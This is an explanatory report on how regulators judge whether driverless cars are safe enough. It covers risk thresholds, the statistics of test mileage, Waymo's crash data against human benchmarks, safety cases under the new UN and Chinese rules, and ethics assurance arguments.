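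Some participants may have endorsed a much stricter standard than the one in the draft, so the increase in support is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it was above the standard of the average driver, after they had seen a graph that presented it as a "golden standard". Some participants thought that it described the top 5% of drivers, and one thought that half of all drivers met it. The researchers recommended defining it as the standard of the very best drivers. The government's definition is looser, since it contrasts careful and competent drivers with an average that includes drunk and distracted ones. By that definition, 900 of the 1,000 drivers in the earlier example could qualify.

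Surveys support the idea that people expect machines to be safer than humans. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human drivers or self-driving vehicles. They concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer a partial explanation. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

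People may also judge a single crash differently when the car is automated. O'Malley (2026) reports in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History* that after a Waymo car and a motorbike collided in south London in June 2026, many people online treated a photograph of the scene as proof that such cars were dangerous. Few would draw the same conclusion about human drivers from one collision. But online comments are weak evidence of what most people think, and some workshop participants were more forgiving. One urban non-driver argued that society gives human drivers some leniency and should give automated cars the same chance. After the workshops, 89% agreed that the same standard could apply to both, up from 55%.

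How far a regulator should follow these expectations depends on the reasons for them. Overconfidence about one's own driving is a poor reason to delay a car that would save lives. Better reasons to expect more of a machine are that a software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, and that a company profits from a risk other people bear. Several respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence also compared driverless cars with trains and aircraft, which the public already holds to stricter standards than drivers. These reasons support a standard above the average driver, but they don't justify using a survey's "four to five times" as a threshold.

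### Whose acceptance counts

The Oxford researchers Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt raise a more basic objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, so a system counts as trustworthy once experts have found its risks acceptable. People may still distrust it, for example because they distrust the authority that uses it. Laux and colleagues therefore doubt that the Act will produce the public trust the EU has promised.

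The Act's wording gives them some support. The Act requires the remaining risks of a high-risk system to be acceptable but doesn't specify to whom. For most listed uses, the maker therefore initially decides what is acceptable.

The best argument against letting public trust decide what is safe enough relies on Duenser and Douglas's distinction between trust and trustworthiness. A system can be trustworthy whether or not people trust it. A regulator that judged cars by public trust might approve a dangerous one because it was well advertised, or ban a safe one because of a damaging photograph. Estimating risk takes expertise, and nobody should rely on a system whose risks are too high, even if it is popular.

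This reply works for estimating a risk but not for deciding whether to accept it. An engineer may be able to predict that a fleet will cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 75 while killing ten more pedestrians, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to accept that exchange on the pedestrians' behalf. In Britain, ministers will make the choice and Parliament will vote on the principles behind it. The workshop participants also thought that government should set the standard, and they were wary of letting companies set or assess their own. The objection is strongest against the AI Act, which leaves more of the choice to the companies that sell the systems.

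## Testing whether a system meets the threshold

Suppose a regulator requires driverless cars to kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In the United States, about one person dies per 100 million miles driven. Cars five times as dangerous would kill someone about every 20 million miles, so a small test fleet could run for years without a death. A test with no deaths can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and makers have to combine several kinds of evidence.

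### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | How the software handles millions of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave as they do in the simulator |
| **Test track** | Whether the actual car stops for a dummy child, many times over in the same conditions | How the car handles situations that nobody thought of staging |
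| **Road trial with a safety driver** | Which real situations the car can't yet handle | What would have happened if the driver had not taken over |
| **Operating record without a driver** | How often the car crashes in service | Events too rare to have happened yet, and performance in new places or after a software change |

The operating record is the most direct evidence, but most of it is collected after approval. Before then, companies often cite disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that extrapolating the trend in disengagements helps with planning but can't support a safety claim. The number can fall because the car has improved or because the safety drivers have become more relaxed.

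Self-driving cars cover far more test miles in simulation than on roads. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. Simulated miles are of little use as evidence unless the simulator is credible. The basic check is to recreate runs that a real car has already made and compare the results.

Comparisons between simulator and track results have to focus on failures. If a car fails to stop in time in ten of 1,000 track runs, a simulator could reproduce all 990 successful runs but only two of the failures. It would agree with the track 99.2% of the time while missing 80% of the failures, much like the melanoma program that always answered "no".

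Testers should also compare each part of the simulator with real-world data separately, because errors can cancel out. If the simulated brakes are too strong and the simulated pedestrians step out too suddenly, the simulator may still produce the right number of collisions. Testers should fix the permitted difference in advance and use runs that the developers did not use to tune the simulator. Even then, the check covers only the conditions they compared, so comparisons made only on dry roads don't show whether the simulator is accurate on ice.

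### How much a clean record proves

Let *p* be the probability of a fatal crash in any one mile, and assume that *p* stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

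*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

At 95% confidence, a car that has driven a million miles without a crash could still have a true rate of up to three crashes per million miles. The 95% means that a car with a higher rate would have at least a 95% chance of crashing during those miles. It isn't the probability that this car's rate is three or lower, which also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand.

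By the same formula, if a car completed one of California's 50,000-mile test phases without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 3 / 50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles that are serious enough to report to the police, according to an estimate in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A phase that short can expose gross faults, but a car that crashed ten times as often as a person would have a fair chance of completing it without a crash.

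In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That distance would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

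Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo added about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would cover 275 million in about 16 months. But Waymo drove those miles after regulators had allowed its cars on the road, and a company with a new car has no such record. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how reliable a car's AI components are in different situations, still treats proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophic events.

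A requirement of 275 million miles without a death would also exclude many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing, and one that killed a tenth as many would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would show that a car's injury rate was no worse. But a regulator can't assume that a car that causes few injuries will also cause few deaths. It might hardly ever bump another car in traffic and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

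### Using what people know before the test

Companies usually simulate a car, test it on a track and check parts of its software before putting it on public roads. Bayesian inference combines these results with the car's road record. An assessor first uses the results to estimate how likely each possible crash rate is (the prior), then updates that estimate as the car drives more miles.

The standard method needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors could justify. Many instead choose a curve that is mathematically convenient. The answer depends heavily on that choice when the data contain few or no crashes, though the choice would hardly matter if there were many.

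Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less information from the assessor. She states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit her statement.

In this example, the pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% on a car that is only just worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to expose. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A very safe car would almost certainly drive *n* miles without a death, while the slightly bad car would do so with probability of about *e*^(−*np*), where *p* is the human death rate. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about *e*^(*np*), and the number of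 miles needed is

*n* ≈ ln(19/9) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 69 million.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give the same figure, a quarter of the 275 million miles needed without a prior. Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the assessor is already 90% confident before testing that the system meets the threshold. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 270 million miles, and one who started at 95% would need none, because she would already have the confidence the test was meant to provide.

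The method prevents an assessor from adding assumptions by accident, but it doesn't show whether the 90% is right. There is reason to be cautious about such figures, because even expensive projects that checked their software have had serious faults. Bishop and colleagues point out that the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

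The chance that a safety analysis is wrong can also matter more than the risk it estimates. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system that has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission if its safety analysis is right. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the original estimate to 1 in 100 million would barely change that result. Reducing the chance that the analysis is wrong would lower the overall figure, as would evidence that the system is still fairly safe if the analysis is wrong.

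### Justifying the next period

Bishop and colleagues ask whether a fleet is likely to get through a limited next period without a mishap, rather than whether a car is safe for its whole life. If the fleet succeeds, they treat that as evidence that it can get through a longer period. They call this "bootstrapping" confidence.

Let *P* be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, nobody knows how often the fault will cause a mishap, so the method assumes the worst rate for the decision at hand. This is an intermediate rate, because a fault that causes frequent mishaps would already have caused some, and one that causes them extremely rarely will probably not cause one soon.

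Take a next period as long as all the driving so far, and let *h* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period cleanly. After a clean past, the probability of a clean next period is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*h*²) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*h*).

If *P* is 82%, this is lowest when *h* is just under a half, and the lowest value is 95%. So an assessor who is 82% confident that there is no dangerous fault, and has seen one clean period, can be at least 95% confident about another period of the same length. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence needed for other cases:

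| Next period, compared with all driving so far | For 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-fifth as long** | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| **Equally long** | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| **Three times as long** | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| **100 times as long** | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The assessor needs only modest prior confidence if the next period is short. If it is 100 times as long as the past period, she needs to be almost as confident before seeing the clean record as she wants to be afterwards, so the record adds very little to her confidence.

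In one example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to ignore during a short trial. Her confidence is modest partly because she is unsure how realistic the simulations were. She wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each stage, so each stage can involve up to three times as much driving as all the previous ones combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 car-months, she can allow another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars. The risk of a mishap over the whole trial is never much more than her initial 20% doubt.

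The calculation limits the amount of driving, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. With a prior of about 92% and a target of 95%, a clean year justifies about five more years of driving for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half if the company adds cars at a steady rate.

The argument holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same, or if the maker shows that any change did not make them more dangerous. An accident-free summer, for example, is weak evidence that a car will drive safely in winter. A single accident also destroys the confidence built up so far. This is reasonable in a short trial but not for a large fleet, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have an accident. Bishop and colleagues therefore think the method suits trucks in a mine for their whole working life, but driverless cars only in their early trials. Related work relaxes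 some of these conditions. Zhao and colleagues allow for a few failures in the record, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives further worst-case predictions of failure-free operation.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has now driven enough miles for a direct comparison with human drivers, at least for injuries. Its crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and the mileage comes from Waymo itself. Other companies must also report crashes, but they do not have to disclose their mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it.

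Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and official traffic estimates. They used data from the counties where Waymo operates, counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. According to Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub, where the company publishes its results, they also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. They raised the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

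The peer-reviewed version of this work is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. It sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the 11 types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

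By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million autonomous miles by June 2026. *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) says the September update reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Waymo (2026) estimated that 841 injury crashes had been avoided, and converted that to a number of people by assuming at least one injury per crash.

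In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published its own analysis comparing about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities. Because Waymo must report even a scrape, the institute first removed crashes too minor to involve the police. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* reports that the institute judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough to include, and that 64 of those had happened in autonomous mode. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure.

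The results by city differ more:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to December 2025 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| **Los Angeles** | 64% fewer | 71% fewer |
| **San Francisco** | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| **Austin** | 80% fewer | 4% more |

The columns measure different things over different periods, so they don't have to match. Waymo was still testing in Austin during the institute's study and had driven few miles there, compared with 10.7 million by the end of 2025. If human drivers would have had two crashes over the same distance, one extra Waymo crash would change the result by 50 percentage points. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that the cars were worse in Austin, and the study can't show that they were better either.

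The institute's study makes Waymo's results more credible because an outside body chose the method. However, the study also relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so it does not check the underlying data. Its lead author, Eric Teoh, warned that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### What the record shows about deaths

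Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock said a car would need to drive without a death. But Waymo's hub counts deaths only as part of a category called "serious injury or worse". The published rates up to December 2025 imply three such crashes in 170.7 million miles, compared with about 38 for the human benchmark. The rates don't show how many of Waymo's three crashes, if any, were fatal.

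Even an exact count of deaths would be weak evidence of how the cars compare with human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. If nobody had died, the 95% upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. With one death, the limit would be about 1.7. With two, it would be about 2.3, so the data could not rule out a death rate twice that of human drivers. The national rate is also a poor benchmark here, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

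Such small numbers depend heavily on luck and on what other drivers do. On 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital, and local reporters identified the most seriously injured as the driver of the speeding car. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does, so if that driver had died, the death would have counted the same as one caused by Waymo's software. Over billions of miles this would even out, but a regulator that expects only three deaths should investigate each one as well as count it.

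### How such comparisons can mislead

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate, so the correction is an obvious target for criticism. In the data to December 2025, the corrected human rate was 3.90 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's was 0.71. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.65, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything makes its cars look slightly worse by comparison.

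Waymo's injury rate would be somewhat lower than that of human drivers even if its cars drove no better, because an empty Waymo has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study involved an empty Waymo. Airbag deployments provide a partial check, since they depend more on the force of a crash than on who is in the car. To December 2025, Waymo's cars had 83% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

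The roads and hours being compared also have to match. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day because its traffic data are annual averages. TechSpot reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, which could mean that the cars detect objects less well at night or just that taxis operate late. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the DMV could not have used it to judge whether Waymo's cars were safe there before the construction-zone incidents of November 2026.

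Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver. Britain's "careful and competent" driver would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. Even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, their rate would be about 1.95 per million miles, almost three times Waymo's.

Waymo changed its software repeatedly while the miles accumulated, and it pools all the versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. A bad update may barely change the pooled rate. At 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 193 in 271 million miles. A version that doubled the rate for ten million miles would add about seven, raising the overall rate only to 0.74. An average can also hide a specific fault, such as the one that led Waymo to recall its software over stopped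 school buses.

Waymo also chooses which outcomes to put first. Its choices are reasonable, because injuries matter more than scratches, and anyone can download the data on minor crashes. Waymo (2025) also publishes release notes that record changes of method, so outsiders can check whether a better result comes from better driving. But the headline figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't count untouched human-driven cars either. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the injuries would not count. The figures also leave out blocked fire engines and stranded passengers, which matter to a regulator.

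Assessors can also give a good record too much weight when a system moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a clean record in one setting should count in another. In its example, an assessor is initially 80% confident in the system, then sees 200 clean test scenarios in the new setting. With no evidence from the old setting, her confidence would be 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%, and more of them would hardly help, because she can't be sure that the system is as reliable in the new setting as in the old one. Waymo's miles in San Francisco are therefore useful evidence for San Diego, but an assessor can't count them as miles driven in San Diego.

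Using one company's safety record as evidence for another company's cars is much harder to justify. A rival's car may have different sensors, software and operating limits, and even the same model of car would perform differently with another company's software. Waymo's results show that a driverless taxi can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. A regulator can take that as a reason to let a rival begin a small trial, but the rival's cars still have to pass it.

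## Judging the safety case

A company that wants approval for a driverless car can give a regulator thousands of test results, but it also has to explain why those results show the car is safe enough for the streets where it will drive. A safety case is that explanation, written as an argument with supporting evidence. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and they now often inform approvals in aviation, defence and healthcare, according to Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. A safety case gives reasons to believe a system is safe, but new evidence can overturn them.

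### The parts of a safety case

Consider an imaginary driverless shuttle that runs along a 2 km route between a railway station and a hospital at up to 18 km/h. Its maker claims that it is acceptably safe on that route. To support the claim, the maker lists the ways in which the shuttle could hurt someone. A list for low-speed automated vehicles by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) includes collisions, hard braking, doors, fire, and medical emergencies or assaults on board. The maker then argues that it has dealt with each hazard. For a pedestrian in the shuttle's path, that part of the case might look like this (the figures are invented):

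| Part | What it contains | In the shuttle's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | What the maker says is true | The shuttle stops in time for anyone who steps out at least 7 metres ahead |
| **Argument** | Why the evidence supports the claim | From full speed, the shuttle travels 2.5 metres while it reacts and 2.5 metres while it brakes, which leaves 2 metres to spare |
| **Evidence** | Test results, analyses and records | The shuttle stopped within 5 metres in all of 1,000 track runs with a dummy |
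| **Assumptions** | What has to hold for the argument to work | Mechanics keep the brakes in the condition tested, and barriers prevent people from stepping out any closer |
| **Counter-evidence** | Results that count against the claim, and the maker's response | In a road trial, the shuttle twice reacted late to people in dark clothes at dusk, so the maker limited the service to daylight |

The maker answered the counter-evidence by narrowing the claim. This is legitimate, but a reviewer should check that the operator can enforce the new limit, especially in winter, when hospital visitors travel home after dark.

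Another part of the case claims that standing passengers will not fall when the shuttle brakes. The maker tested this with volunteers, and none of them fell. But the shuttle slowed by 2 metres per second every second in those tests, and by 5 in the tests with the dummy. At the gentler setting, a shuttle travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) with a reaction time of half a second needs

5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 2) = 8.75 metres

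to stop. It would hit a person who stepped out 7 metres ahead at about 9.5 km/h. At the harder setting it would stop in time, but nobody has tested whether the passengers would stay on their feet.

Each claim has good evidence, so a reviewer who read them separately could accept both. She should instead check whether the shuttle had the same settings in every test. If the settings differed, the maker could fix the problem by requiring everyone to sit and wear a belt, or by slowing the shuttle to 13 km/h, a speed from which gentle braking stops it in about 5 metres.

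### The UN driving rules

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make the safety case central to approving driverless vehicles. They take two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law. A government approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and an assessor designated by the country reviews it under Regulation No. 26.

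Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the June vote, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The January date is correct for Regulation 185, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. The global regulation needed only the June vote to be formally established, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, but it has no legal force in a country that has not adopted it.

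Both sets of rules require a maker to run a safety management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to find risks, assign responsibility for them and act on them throughout a vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically, according to Sidley. An auditor of the shuttle's maker might trace who heard about the two late reactions at dusk, how quickly they heard, and whether they had the authority to stop the trial.

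The maker must also show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The January draft even covered the qualifications of the staff who run the simulator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry trade association, objected that regulators should assess whether the simulator's results are reliable, not the credentials of individual employees.

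The safety case has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, much the same benchmark as in the British draft principles. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, summarises draft guidance that lets each maker explain how it applies that benchmark. One maker could compare its crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers, while another could show that its cars leave cyclists as much room as a careful driver would. The guidance gives no preference to either approach, so an authority may have to compare cases based on different measures.

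The car industry and its critics both dislike this vagueness. The Alliance says the benchmark cannot yet be measured, and Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, says it is insufficient without objective criteria. In the meantime, the Alliance would rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk", which is not quantified either.

Every vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores safety-related data, protects it from tampering and makes it available in a standard format. After a crash like the one that ended Cruise, officials could check the company's account against the recorder's data. Makers must report serious events and longer-term trends to the authorities, and use what they learn to revise the safety case. If passengers on the shuttle began to fall, the maker could no longer rely on its test with volunteers. The FIA, the international motoring federation, also sees operational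 experience as the true test of these systems (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Regulation 185 still has gaps. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements that no assessment provision covers and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The official guidance may help, but according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum will not vote on it until March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

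### Why the rules rely on argument

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The European Union, citing complexity, requires documentation as well as tests in its own regulation on fully automated vehicles.

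A fixed test works for seat belts because they all do the same job and engineers know what forces they must withstand. A driverless vehicle will meet more situations than any list of tests could include, and a maker that knows the list can tune its software to pass. A test designed for a motorway lorry would also reveal little about a hospital shuttle. A test drive of reasonable length can't show that a vehicle's death rate is low enough, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death.

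Relying on argument makes decisions less predictable, because two reviewers can disagree about the same safety case, while two laboratories running the same braking test should get the same result. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so the Alliance suggests putting any duty to write a safety case in a separate rule about documentation. It also objects to a line in the draft that automated driving "shall not cause collisions". This would be impossible to verify as a pass mark, because no number of collision-free tests rules out a later collision. It makes more sense as an aim, with the safety case used to explain how close the vehicle comes to it.

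A simple test can also expose a mistake in a persuasive argument. One emergency stop with weighted dummies standing in the shuttle would have revealed the conflict over braking. The January draft let authorities run such confirmatory tests but did not require them to. They should run at least a few, without telling the maker in advance which ones.

Safety cases are harder to make for some newer vehicles because a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned the drafting group in October 2026 that it is hard to tell how such "end-to-end" systems reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. The shuttle's maker could divide a stop into reacting and braking, and provide evidence for each step separately. The maker of an end-to-end system has fewer steps to examine and must depend more on tests of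 the whole vehicle.

### China's mandatory standard

In August 2026, China released a mandatory national safety standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, including those that need a driver ready to take over, but not automated parking. Makers must manage safety throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests. If the system may need to hand control back to a driver, the vehicle must monitor whether the driver is ready to take it.

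These requirements resemble the UN rules. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rule was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. More detail should help makers know what they must do and help officials treat all makers alike, although detailed rules also go out of date sooner.

The larger difference is with the United States, which voted for the same global text. Its road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027, a month after China's standard becomes compulsory.

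### Extending the argument to ethics

A safety case can show that the shuttle is unlikely to injure anyone without showing that the service is fair. Porter and colleagues propose a template for a broader argument, whose main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. By this they mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. The maker has to show that:

- the system benefits people (beneficence)
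- it causes no unjustified harm (non-maleficence)
- it does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives (autonomy)
- the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected (justice).

Transparency supports all four, because people need information to check the claims.

The maker records the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group in three tables. Suppose that the shuttle's maker solves its braking problem by making everyone sit and wear a belt, but the shuttle has nowhere to secure a wheelchair. Combined into one, the tables might read:

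| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seated passengers** | A ride to the hospital in seven minutes | Bruises from a hard stop | They cannot choose the route |
| **Wheelchair users** | None | A collision while crossing the street | They cannot avoid the shuttle if they need that street |
| **Other pedestrians** | Fewer cars outside the hospital, and a ride if they want one | A collision while crossing the street | The same |
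| **Drivers of the bus it replaces** | None | Losing their jobs | They had no say in the decision |

The template doesn't allow any group to bear risks without benefiting. Those who benefit only slightly must receive something more, and nobody may face an undue limit on their autonomy. The current shuttle plan fails because wheelchair users and bus drivers get nothing in return for their risks.

The maker could instead slow the shuttle to 13 km/h and make it brake gently, so that passengers can stand or use a wheelchair, and the operator could retrain the drivers. The ride would take about two and a half minutes longer. The record should state this added time, who benefits from the change, who agreed to it, and what would reopen the decision, such as a passenger's fall. Porter and colleagues want specialists and affected people to reach the agreement together. The participants compare their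 intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and keep adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In their example of a robotaxi service, the agreement might depend on the city council publishing data on air quality and on compensation for taxi drivers.

The standard is demanding, and people may disagree about when an objection is reasonable. A bus driver could say that no amount of retraining makes up for losing a job she likes. Porter and colleagues worry that powerful participants could dominate the discussion, so they recommend good representation for vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep it on course. They also accept that psychological harm and limits on autonomy have no settled measures. The template is therefore more useful for identifying trade-offs than for resolving them. A regulator could still require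 the tables, because a safety case alone would not have shown that the belts excluded wheelchair users.

### How a safety case can mislead

Makers write safety cases to win approval, so they have a reason to collect only evidence that supports their claims. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people working on it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The inquiry also criticised the project's independent adviser for approving the work without checking it properly.

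A regulator can reduce this bias by requiring the maker to search for evidence against each claim and report what it finds, including failed tests. People who didn't write the case are more likely to find such evidence. An engineer asked to show that the shuttle stops in time would probably be satisfied with 1,000 successful runs, but one asked to find how it could hurt someone might try braking hard with passengers on board.

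Manufacturers may be reluctant to write down what such a search finds. The Alliance fears that people suing a manufacturer in the United States could obtain its safety case and use its internal analyses against it, so it wants those analyses to have legal protection. Protection might make companies more candid, but it could also keep evidence from people injured by a known fault. A narrower rule could protect only companies that acted on the doubts they recorded.

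Reviewers may also lack the skill or access to find what the maker missed. According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft UN rules called for. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, since its members would prefer to sell their cars without a prior review, but the worry is plausible. The Alliance also asks that makers disclose only the minimum necessary. That would make the problem worse, because reviewers often can't tell which test results matter until they have seen them.

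Under Regulation 185, one weak authority could affect many countries because members accept each other's approvals. A carmaker could apply wherever the reviewers ask the fewest questions and then sell its cars in every country that applies the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise the audit provisions. Countries have also started workshops to compare how they apply the rules. Both should help, but an understaffed authority would still need more engineers.

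Paperwork can also become a substitute for safety. When the California commission's staff found Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan complete, they had confirmed that it covered the required topics, which is easier than confirming that its procedures work. The Alliance argues that extensive documentation takes engineers away from improving the vehicle. Consumer Reports also fears a "documentation exercise", but thinks the danger arises when nobody independent checks the documents.

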